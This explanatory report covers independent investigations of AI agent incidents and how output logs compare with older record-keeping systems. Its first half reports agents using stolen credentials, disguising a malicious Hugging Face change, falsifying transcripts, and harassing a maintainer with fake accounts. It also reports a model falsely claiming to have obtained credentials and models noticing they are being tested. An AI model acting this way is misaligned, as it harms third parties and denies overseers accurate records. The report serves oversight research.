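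From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Because the sample was small, the share of messages they could trace to a step might be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. An investigator can use the same test whenever two records cover the same events.

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers noticed only small, obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones.

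The amount of text was also a problem, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the average were only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The researchers therefore relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. They warned that this could weaken the investigation, according to *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

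The AI readers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The AI reader did not clearly describe this as deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

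GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack it analyzed. The researchers saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another company might be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases, but OpenAI would have to let that model read confidential records. Researchers could also plant known events in some transcripts and count how many the AI models find.

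### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It reported that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that the break-in to its own systems continued after 13 July.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

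OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning. OpenAI let the researchers quote only 30 of these word for word, so they had to paraphrase or leave out the others.

Critics objected that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated sets its scope, can cut its findings, and decides whether to invite the same people next time. Some thought the researchers should have refused to continue when they learned the message boards had begun before the period they were allowed to study. TechSpot reported that, in a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal also asked OpenAI about restrictions on independent investigators.

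In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. They did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they say this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions apart from the cuts noted in the report. They also say OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data. They accepted the free credits but no payment.

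The report contains a lot that embarrasses OpenAI, which suggests that the redactions did little to protect the company. The limits on the investigation probably did more harm than the redactions, because the investigators agreed not to examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether similar incidents had happened before. Readers can allow for paraphrased quotations, but they can't tell what evidence those questions would have uncovered.

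### What a rerun adds to a transcript

A transcript records what an agent did in a single run. Investigators can run the model again in the same situation to measure how often it behaves that way, and can change one detail at a time to find out which ones affect its behavior.

The UK AI Security Institute used reruns to investigate an incident in one of its own tests in July 2026. With internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes the reruns.

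The model's attacks don't seem to have been caused mainly by a mistaken belief that the maintainer was an invented character in a test. In some reruns, the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. The institute could not easily have reached this conclusion from the original transcript alone.

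Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Rare behaviour takes many reruns to reproduce. If a model attacks in 2% of runs, 50 reruns have a 64% chance of producing at least one attack, and 150 have a 95% chance. Investigators also need the exact model version, prompts, settings and tools. If the agent used live websites, investigators need saved copies of the pages, which may have changed since the incident.

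In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. They therefore could not test whether the same agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if every exercise had been solvable.

Investigators may have to rely more on reruns as transcripts become less informative. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, based on tests of unreleased models.

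### Incidents that nobody has reported

On 30 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office says that test models from both companies had hacked other organisations, and asks for hearings in Congress.

If a company has kept the records of its old test runs, it can search them for such incidents even without a victim's report or a known phrase like the one OpenAI searched for in the case of the message board. It can look for connections to addresses outside the test network, or for credentials that the test did not supply, and then have people or models read the relevant transcripts. A network log is especially useful because a separate system writes it and the agent may not be able to change it.

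The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that independent testers traced three breaches, apparently Anthropic's, to a single testing vendor. Under Ezell and colleagues' framework, a fault in the vendor's set-up would count as a cause in the agent's surroundings. One transcript might show only that an agent found an open connection. To identify the shared vendor, an investigator would have to compare all three runs and have a record of who set up each test.

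If a person is directing the misuse, investigators can trace the accounts involved. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, closed accounts as it identified them, and notified organisations that had been attacked. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tried to break into about 30 organisations. At the peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second.

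During the campaign, Claude sometimes falsely claimed to have obtained working credentials, or presented public information as secret. Counting every success in the log would have overstated the damage, so investigators needed the victims' records to establish its real extent.

In June 2026 a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee that APT45, a North Korean hacking group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits. A security researcher might send one such prompt, but is less likely to send thousands from connected accounts. Because the accounts alone would not identify the group, investigators normally compare internet addresses, tools and targets with those from earlier attacks.

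### Logs that reveal later changes

An investigator also has to know whether somebody has altered the log. An intruder may want to hide a break-in, or a provider its own mistake. Rein adds that the AI agents themselves might alter the log. He argues that investigators should treat transcripts as untrusted input, and that companies should protect the systems that record them as carefully as anything else critical to security.

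A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The simplest kind is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash computed from its contents together with the previous entry's hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry $i$, $h_i$ is its hash, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data. If someone changes entry 3, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who saved the latest hash before the change can recompute the chain and see that the new hash no longer matches the saved one.

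This takes a lot of work for a large log. To check one early entry among a billion, the bank might need data about nearly all the later entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The provider hashes each entry, then each pair of hashes, then each pair of the results, until only one hash remains, called the root.

Suppose a log has eight entries and the bank's letter is in entry 3. The bank already has the root. The provider gives it entry 3 and three hashes, and the bank proceeds as follows:

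1. It hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. It combines this with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.
3. It combines this with the hash that covers entries 5 to 8.
4. It compares the final result with the root.

If the two are equal, entry 3 was in the log when the provider computed the root, and nobody has changed it since. The bank doesn't see the other seven entries.

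A proof for one entry among $N$ needs about $\log_2 N$ hashes, so each doubling of the log adds only one. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a month of ChatGPT's outputs, at the earlier estimate of 75 billion, a proof would need 37 hashes and the whole tree would take up about 5 terabytes, compared with 190 terabytes for the text.

A provider that controls both the log and the root could change an entry and recompute the root to match. It therefore has to send the root regularly to outside witnesses, such as an auditor, a regulator or another company. The witnesses also need to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest provider could send them different ones. If the provider sends the root every hour, it has at most an hour to change a new entry unnoticed.

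Write-once storage prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or erasing a file until a set date. This can conflict with privacy law if the file contains personal data that the provider has to delete. One solution is to keep only hashes permanently and store the text separately, where it can be deleted. The provider should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can test guesses against the hash.

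The hash remains useful after the provider deletes the text. Suppose a teacher pastes a student's essay into a chatbot, and the student gets a copy of the teacher's record, including the random number, before the provider deletes it. A year later, the student can still use the provider's root to prove that the copy is genuine.

Such a log could also have helped in the New York Times case, where the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of chats. The log's tree would have shown how many entries once existed. If OpenAI had also logged each deletion as a new entry, the court could have checked when the deletions happened.

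These safeguards don't help with an entry that was false when the system wrote it. A hash chain would have preserved the falsified parts of OpenAI's transcripts, and it would also preserve an invented password in an agent's report.

The hashes can't reveal an event that no system recorded, such as the activity lost when the agents' computers restarted. Numbering the entries helps only if the numbers come from outside the logging system. For example, the servers that run the model could count every request, and an auditor could compare that count with the number of entries in the log.

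The best protection against both problems is a second record that the agent can't reach. If a transcript shows an agent running a harmless command but the network log contains a connection to Hugging Face, one of the records must be wrong or incomplete. Outsiders can also test the recording and monitoring systems by attacking them. METR's *Updates* list two such exercises in 2026, each lasting three weeks, that revealed new vulnerabilities in how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal agents.

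### Access for independent investigators

METR published a proposal for independent investigations of serious agent incidents on 28 July 2026, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The table compares the access METR asked for, as The Decoder describes it, with the access Wijk and colleagues received.

| Access in METR's proposal | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with a bit over 90% of the message board activity |
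| Permission to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
| Ideally, experiments that remove part of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. The six days at OpenAI fit the description of a narrower investigation, but nobody has announced a full independent one to follow.

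Companies still decide how much access to give reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

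Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal investigator with legal powers, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. After a plane crash, the board can demand documents and testimony, and the airline must preserve the wreckage and records, including the flight recorders. Arnold and Llerena say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the OpenAI incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

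Their proposal tries to address companies' likely objections. An investigation could begin only after a clearly defined trigger and could cover only the incident itself. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take the lead so that companies did not face several inquiries at once. The agency could also bring in outside experts such as METR.

Legal powers could lead companies to keep fewer logs if they expect the logs to become evidence. A duty to preserve records after an incident doesn't help if the records were never made, so Congress would also have to decide what developers must record beforehand. The state laws on incident reports don't require developers to keep output logs.

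The duty to preserve transcripts would also have to begin before investigators arrive. OpenAI reached its agreement with METR 33 days after agents took over the package store on 26 June. If OpenAI had kept its internal transcripts for only 30 days, the earliest ones from the takeover would already have been deleted.

METR's president told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). An agency that wanted to establish those facts itself would need money for computing as well as legal powers. At the rate Wijk and colleagues spent OpenAI's credits, a six-week investigation would cost about $2.8 million in AI use alone.

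## How older matching and record-keeping systems compare

Stockbrokers and airlines have had to keep records for decades, and online platforms have compared uploads with stored files since the 2000s. An AI output log preserves a record of events for later investigation, as a flight recorder does, and lets people search for matches to a given text, as a plagiarism checker does. Years of error rates, disputes and court rulings from the older systems give some idea of what to expect from AI logs.

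### Lists of known child-abuse images

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, uses hash matching to recognise copies of pictures already identified as child sexual abuse material. An ordinary hash would miss a copy with even one changed pixel, so PhotoDNA converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size and measures how the brightness changes across a grid, which produces a list of 144 numbers. Saving the picture at a lower quality barely changes most of these numbers, so the program reports a match when two lists are close enough. An embedding search works in much the same way, converting text to lists of numbers and looking for lists that are close to each other.

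In 2021, Anish Athalye, a computer scientist at MIT, trained a model that produced rough but recognisable thumbnails from PhotoDNA hashes, although Microsoft says that nobody can turn such a hash back into an image. Vec2Text similarly reconstructs text from embeddings.

Platforms get the hashes from specialist organisations. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of abuse, shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its analysts look at each image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, had 3.2 million hashes and 54 subscribing members. People grade every entry, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. Ordinary users can't add to either list.

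NCMEC also had an outside company audit its list. Concentrix (2024) reviewed all 538,922 images and videos then on the list, each twice, and objected to 59, or about one in 9,100. Fifty did not meet the legal definition, five were cartoons, two videos would not play, and in two cases the reviewers could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

Mistakes in matching are harder to measure. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) repeats an estimate that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is at most 1 in 50 billion. Microsoft checked 9.6 billion items in 2024. At that rate, it would expect about one false match every five years. This holds only if the estimate applies to checking one image against a whole list. If it applied to comparing one image with one hash, checking every item against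 12.1 million hashes would produce 2.3 million false matches a year, about 90 times the 26,000 items Microsoft identified as abuse material.

Companies report much higher error rates to the European Commission, partly because they count different things.

| Company | What it counts as an error | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) |
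| Meta | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of those it acted on | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) |
| Yubo, a social app | Automatic flags for grooming on which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |

Google's figure is the share of flags that were wrong, which depends on how rare the material is. Microsoft found about one abuse image or video in every 370,000 items. If that proportion held and the false positive rate were 1 in 50 billion, less than 0.001% of flags would be wrong. Google's 0.54% is hundreds of times higher, so accidental matches at that rate can't explain it. Google may use a looser setting to catch more altered copies, or its reviewers may disagree with the people who classified the original image. Meta's figure leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. Yubo has the highest rate because it looks for new material and grooming, which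 can't be found by matching against a list of known files.

A person who thinks a platform has made a mistake appeals to the platform. In 2024 Meta's users in the EU appealed decisions on about 76,900 items and won 2.3% of the time. Google's users appealed 216 account suspensions and got 19 accounts back. The European Commission had not heard of anybody taking such a complaint to court.

A list of known files works well for child sexual abuse imagery because offenders keep sharing the same files. The Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* cites Google's estimate that about 90% of the imagery it reports is already known, and NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. But a fraudster can ask an AI for a new letter for every victim, so a shared list of fraudulent letters would catch little besides reused templates.

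Hash matching also fails where the platform can't see the file. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the worldwide fall in reports partly to end-to-end encryption, which stops services from reading users' messages. Similarly, AI providers can't log the outputs of models that people run on their own computers.

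### Apple's plan to check photos on phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. A program called NeuralHash would compute a code, or hash, for each photo, and a form of private set intersection would hide from the phone's owner whether the photo matched. Apple could view the matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them. An employee would then check them before Apple reported anything. To reduce the risk of one government abusing the system, Apple would use only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied.

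Apple set the threshold at 30 because it expected occasional errors. When it tested 100 million ordinary photos, three produced false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million. If $\lambda$ is the expected number of false matches in somebody's collection, the chance of at least 30 is

$$\sum_{k=30}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For a person with a million photos, $\lambda$ is 1 and this chance is about 10⁻³³. Apple promised a risk of less than one in a trillion per account per year. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and doesn't account for people who create false matches on purpose.

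On 18 August a developer published a copy of NeuralHash, extracted from software already on iPhones. Within hours, somebody had produced a patch of grey noise with the same hash as a photo of a dog. An attacker who knew a hash on the list could alter a harmless picture to match it and send the picture to a victim. Apple replied that the published version was not final, and that a second, secret hash check on its servers would reject such fakes. An AI provider could likewise check each match with a second method that outsiders can't test.

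More than 90 civil-society organisations asked Apple to drop the plan. They feared that governments would demand the addition of hashes of other images, such as protest photographs, and nobody could tell from the hashes what the list contained. Apple said it would refuse such demands. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 an Apple executive gave a reason similar to the critics', that such scanning could enable wider surveillance.

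Part of the anger at Apple was about a company searching people's own phones, which doesn't apply to text already on a provider's servers. The fear of wider surveillance applies more strongly to an output log. A government that wanted to find protest photographs would first have had to get them onto Apple's list. It could submit a political leaflet to an output log search as easily as the bank submits its letter, because the log already contains whatever the model wrote.

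### Terrorist material

In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members share hashes of terrorist material. Its database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025). Member companies add the entries. The material generally has to come from a group on a United Nations sanctions list, belong to a category such as attackers' manifestos, or come from an attack for which GIFCT has activated its incident response. GIFCT activated it 7 times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, according to its report *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

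Each member decides what to do about a match, so a person whose video is removed has to appeal to the platform that removed it. No overall error rate for the database appears to be public. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes work with START, an American terrorism research consortium, on ways to make the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT planned to adopt the resulting recommendations during 2025.

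Even a perfect match can lead to a bad decision. Sharing an abuse image is a crime in almost any context, but a news programme or a human rights group may have a good reason to show a terrorist video. Context matters for AI text too. If the bank published the fraudulent letter to warn its customers, the warning would also match the provider's log.

### Music and film on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID compares each uploaded video with recordings that copyright owners have supplied. It stores fingerprints of the recordings' sound, pictures and melodies, so it can recognise a song even when it plays in the background of a home video. When it finds a match, it makes a claim for the owner, who can block the video, track it or take its advertising revenue.

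TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million of that year's claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of the disputes. Owners therefore withdrew or failed to defend about 8.7 million claims. If all the undisputed claims were correct, about one in 300 Content ID claims would be wrong.

In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert describe privately uploading several thousand videos to test YouTube's Content ID. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They consider the matching technology advanced and blame most of the wrong flags on copyright trolls, people who claim rights they don't have. They say enforcement favors major record labels over independent ones, mainly because of YouTube's rules on who may use the system.

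A matching system can make many errors and still receive few disputes. Suppose people upload 1,000 videos with protected music and 100 with music that anyone may use. At the rates in the test, Content ID makes 550 correct claims and 45 wrong ones. If uploaders dispute 0.51% of these 595 claims, they file about three disputes, so at least 42 of the 45 wrong claims go unchallenged. Many uploaders may not notice or care, since over 90% of claims only redirect advertising revenue, and a video such as a holiday film earns none. An AI provider that measured its false matches by counting complaints would underestimate them in the same way.

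Only 7,626 copyright owners had access to YouTube's Content ID in 2025, and 4,454 used it. YouTube reserves it mainly for businesses such as film studios, record labels and collecting societies. Anyone can ask for a video's removal through a web form, but YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of those requests to be likely false claims of ownership.

A bad entry in Content ID does more harm than a bad request, because the system applies the entry automatically. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* repeats YouTube's example of a news channel that supplied NASA's footage of a Mars rover as its own. Content ID then made claims against everyone who had used the footage, including NASA. Famous or pasted text can cause the same problem in an output log, and the provider records it automatically, without anyone claiming to own it.

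A dispute goes first to the owner who made the claim. The owner has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or file a formal request for removal, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. If the owner reinstates it, the uploader may be able to appeal, and the owner then has seven days to respond (*Appeal a Content ID claim*). Uploaders who appealed in 2025 won 75% of the time, but those who lose an appeal risk having the video removed and getting a strike against their channel. Fewer than 1% of the 10,698 disputes that got past this procedure led to a lawsuit.

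This procedure would work badly for an output log. If a student's essay matched because a teacher had pasted it into a chatbot, the student would first have to convince that same teacher.

### Turnitin's archive of student papers

Turnitin, which many schools and universities use to check for plagiarism, is the closest parallel to an output log. It compares each new paper with web pages, publications and an archive of more than a billion earlier student papers. Unless the institution or teacher has chosen otherwise, it then adds the new paper to the archive, whether or not the paper looks suspicious. Most entries are therefore innocent, as in an output log, and both systems have to compare their entries with a text of unknown origin.

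The result is a percentage and a report that highlights the matching passages and links them to their sources. Turnitin doesn't present the percentage as proof of plagiarism. A paper with a score of 25% may contain only quotations and a long bibliography, while one with 5% may contain a stolen paragraph. There is no simple false positive rate to publish, because a teacher decides what the matches mean. In 2020 an international group of researchers tested 15 programs of this kind and found that they were much better at finding copied text than reworded or translated text. (Turnitin also sells a detector for AI writing, but that judges the style of a text and doesn't search the archive.)

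In a plagiarism archive, a student's paper can match their own earlier work almost sentence for sentence if they submit a draft in one course and the finished paper in another. An archive also can't establish who wrote something first, so if a classmate steals an essay and submits it a day before the author does, the author's copy looks plagiarised.

A teacher who finds a match with a paper from another university can see the matching passages, but needs permission from the other teacher to read the whole paper. An accused student appeals to their own university, which can look at drafts and hear an explanation. Papers can stay in the archive for years after the student leaves, and a student who wants one removed generally has to ask the university to request its removal.

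Four American school students sued Turnitin's owner for copying their work into its archive. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that the copying was fair use, because the company used the papers only for comparison and did not damage any market for them. The ruling concerned copyright, so it doesn't settle whether an AI provider may keep private conversations.

With Turnitin, PhotoDNA and Content ID, suspicion falls on the person who submits or uploads the new file. In Turnitin's case, that person is a student the university can already identify, and the author of the stored paper is usually the person whose work somebody copied. With an output log, the bank supplies the text and suspicion falls on whoever is behind the stored record. A search can therefore expose somebody who has no connection with the bank and doesn't know that anyone was looking.

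### Phone and internet records in Europe

After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006. It required member states to make phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. The companies had to keep these records for six months to two years, but did not have to keep what people said or wrote.

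The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014, in a case brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. However, it held that they could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships in detail, and that collecting them about almost everyone could make people feel constantly watched. An interference this serious had to be limited to what was strictly necessary, and the Court found that the directive failed in several ways:

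- It covered everybody, including people with no link to any crime and those with a duty of secrecy, such as lawyers.
- It did not define which crimes were serious enough to justify access, or require a court or independent body to approve each request.
- It set the retention period without distinguishing between more and less useful kinds of data.
- It did not ensure that companies would protect the data well, keep it in the EU and destroy it afterwards.

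National governments then tried to keep or write their own laws, and the Court gradually defined what they may require.

| Year | Case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tele2 Sverige and Watson | Countries may not require companies to keep everybody's traffic and location data to fight crime, but may target particular people or places |
| 2020 | La Quadrature du Net | General retention is allowed for a limited time during a serious threat to national security; companies may also have to keep internet addresses to help fight serious crime |
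| 2022 | SpaceNet | A German law was still too broad, although it required only 4 weeks for location data and 10 weeks for other traffic data |
| 2024 | Second La Quadrature du Net case | France may use retained internet addresses to identify people suspected of online piracy, if companies keep the addresses strictly separate from more revealing data |

These rulings concern laws that force companies to keep data. When a provider chooses to keep a log, the GDPR applies instead. But the rulings would be a serious obstacle to an EU law that made every chatbot provider keep every conversation. In 2014 the Court said the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact because it did not give access to the content of communications, but a law on output logs would cover content. The German case also suggests that a short retention period would not be enough to make such a law valid.

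After Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the national data retention law in March 2010, the Max Planck Institute for criminal law in Freiburg compared the share of crimes that police solved with and without retention. It also looked at Switzerland, which had long required companies to keep such data. The institute found no sign that losing the data had lowered the share of crimes solved.

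This is weaker evidence against retention than it sounds. German police recorded about 6 million crimes a year at the time. If the data had helped police solve 5,000 more, the share of crimes solved would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from normal yearly variation. Police could also point to individual cases, especially of child abuse online, in which an internet address was their only lead. The data probably helped in some cases, but nobody has shown that it measurably affected crime as a whole.

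EU officials who evaluated the directive in 2011 found that about 70% of the data police requested was no more than three months old, and about 90% no more than six months old. Nobody has measured how quickly AI misuse comes to light, so these numbers are a useful substitute. They fit the earlier formula for surviving records, $1-2^{-R/m}$, if half of all requests arrive within about 53 days. If requests about AI misuse arrived at the same speed, a 30-day log would still have the record in about a third of cases, and a 90-day log in about 70%. The real shares could be lower, because police had no reason to ask for data that companies had already deleted.

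### Stockbrokers' messages

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years, and many account records for six. The messages must be easily accessible for the first two years. If a broker used a chatbot to write to a client, the rule would cover that message too.

For 25 years the SEC required brokers who stored these records electronically to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, brokers can instead keep an audit trail that shows who changed or deleted a record and when, and that lets the original be restored. The SEC and the industry's own regulator, FINRA, can demand copies. Brokers must also name a senior employee or an outside company that will supply the records if the broker doesn't.

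Some employees responded to the rule by using channels that their firms did not record. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage business $125 million after staff discussed work over WhatsApp, text messages and personal email, and it later penalised many other firms for the same failure. This is displacement, as when a fraudster switches to a local AI model. But the SEC could fine the firm for the missing messages regardless of their content, which gave the firm a reason to stop its staff from using those channels. The same approach could work for a deployer whose employees use an unapproved chatbot, but not for a fraudster at home, because there is no employer to fine.

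### Flight recorders

Airliners carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements, such as speed, altitude and control positions. Many voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound. A 2024 US law requires voice recorders on new airliners to keep 25 hours and gives operators until 2030 to replace those on existing airliners.

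Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders both record over their oldest data. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the crew landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder before it recorded over the sound of the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had no cockpit audio to study. An AI log that is kept for only 30 days can lose evidence in the same way, and AI misuse is rarely noticed as quickly as a plane accident.

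A flight recorder's sealed case protects the data from impact, fire and deep water, and the crew can't edit what it has stored. The crew is protected mainly by law. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings to the public, although the agency may publish a transcript of the relevant parts. Courts can order the use of a recording only under strict conditions, and parties to a lawsuit can't use the NTSB's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Pilots' unions have long resisted wider use of the recordings, and these limits help make the recordings acceptable to them.

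### Which features suit AI logs

| System | Scope | Period | Access | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-abuse hash lists | Files that people have classified as abuse material | Until somebody removes the entry | Platforms that use the list; police receive reports | Human review of entries, outside audit |
| GIFCT database | Terrorist material that members have added | Until somebody removes the entry | Member companies | Criteria for entries; each member decides what to remove |
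| Content ID | Works from approved copyright owners | Until the owner or YouTube removes the entry | YouTube; owners see claims on their works | Limited access, disputes and appeals |
| Turnitin | Most papers that students submit | No general limit | Teachers see matching passages | Human judgement, permission to read other universities' papers |
| EU Data Retention Directive (annulled) | Almost everyone's connection records, without content | 6 months to 2 years | National authorities | Mostly left to national law |
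| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers' business records | Usually 3 or 6 years | The firm and its regulators | Unerasable storage or an audit trail |
| Flight recorders | Sound and measurements from each flight | 2 or 25 hours, then recorded over | Accident investigators | Sealed case, limits on publication and use in court |
| Typical AI log for business accounts | Prompts and outputs on any subject | Up to 30 days | The provider; courts and police with legal authority | Depend on the provider and contract |

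Reviewers cannot check every entry in an AI log in advance, so they have to check entries after a match instead. If people looked at each of ChatGPT's estimated 75 billion monthly outputs three times, as NCMEC does with its files, and took ten seconds each time, the work would require about 3.9 million full-time reviewers.

Apple's rule of waiting for several matches would help an investigator who has several texts. If the bank submitted three different letters and all of them matched records under the same access key, the matches would be unlikely to be a coincidence. Three copies of one template would be little better evidence than one copy, because the same stock wording could cause all three matches.

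Showing the matching passages first, as Turnitin does, would also suit an AI log, since a reviewer could often reject a false match without reading the rest of the conversation. The 2024 ruling on internet addresses supports storing account names separately from the text.

The provider of an AI log would have to notify users whose outputs match a search, a protection that older matching systems can mostly do without. In those systems, people usually learn about a match because a video disappears, an account closes or a teacher asks about a paper. Without notice, a user whose stored output matched the bank's letter might never find out about the search and so couldn't appeal. The provider might delay the notice if an immediate warning would let a fraudster destroy evidence.

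Legal limits like those on cockpit recordings could work for accidents involving AI agents. If an agent deleted a company's files, investigators would want to see the instruction that led it to do so, and the employee who wrote the instruction might share it more willingly if the employer could not use it to discipline them. The same protection would defeat the purpose of a search in a fraud case, which is to identify the person responsible.

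Keeping records for three years, as brokers do, makes the most sense for deployers in similar businesses. A bank already keeps its letters to customers, and a log of what its assistant writes to them would cover little besides banking. A general chatbot's log, however, would hold three years of conversations about people's illnesses, quarrels and job applications, most of which no investigator would need.
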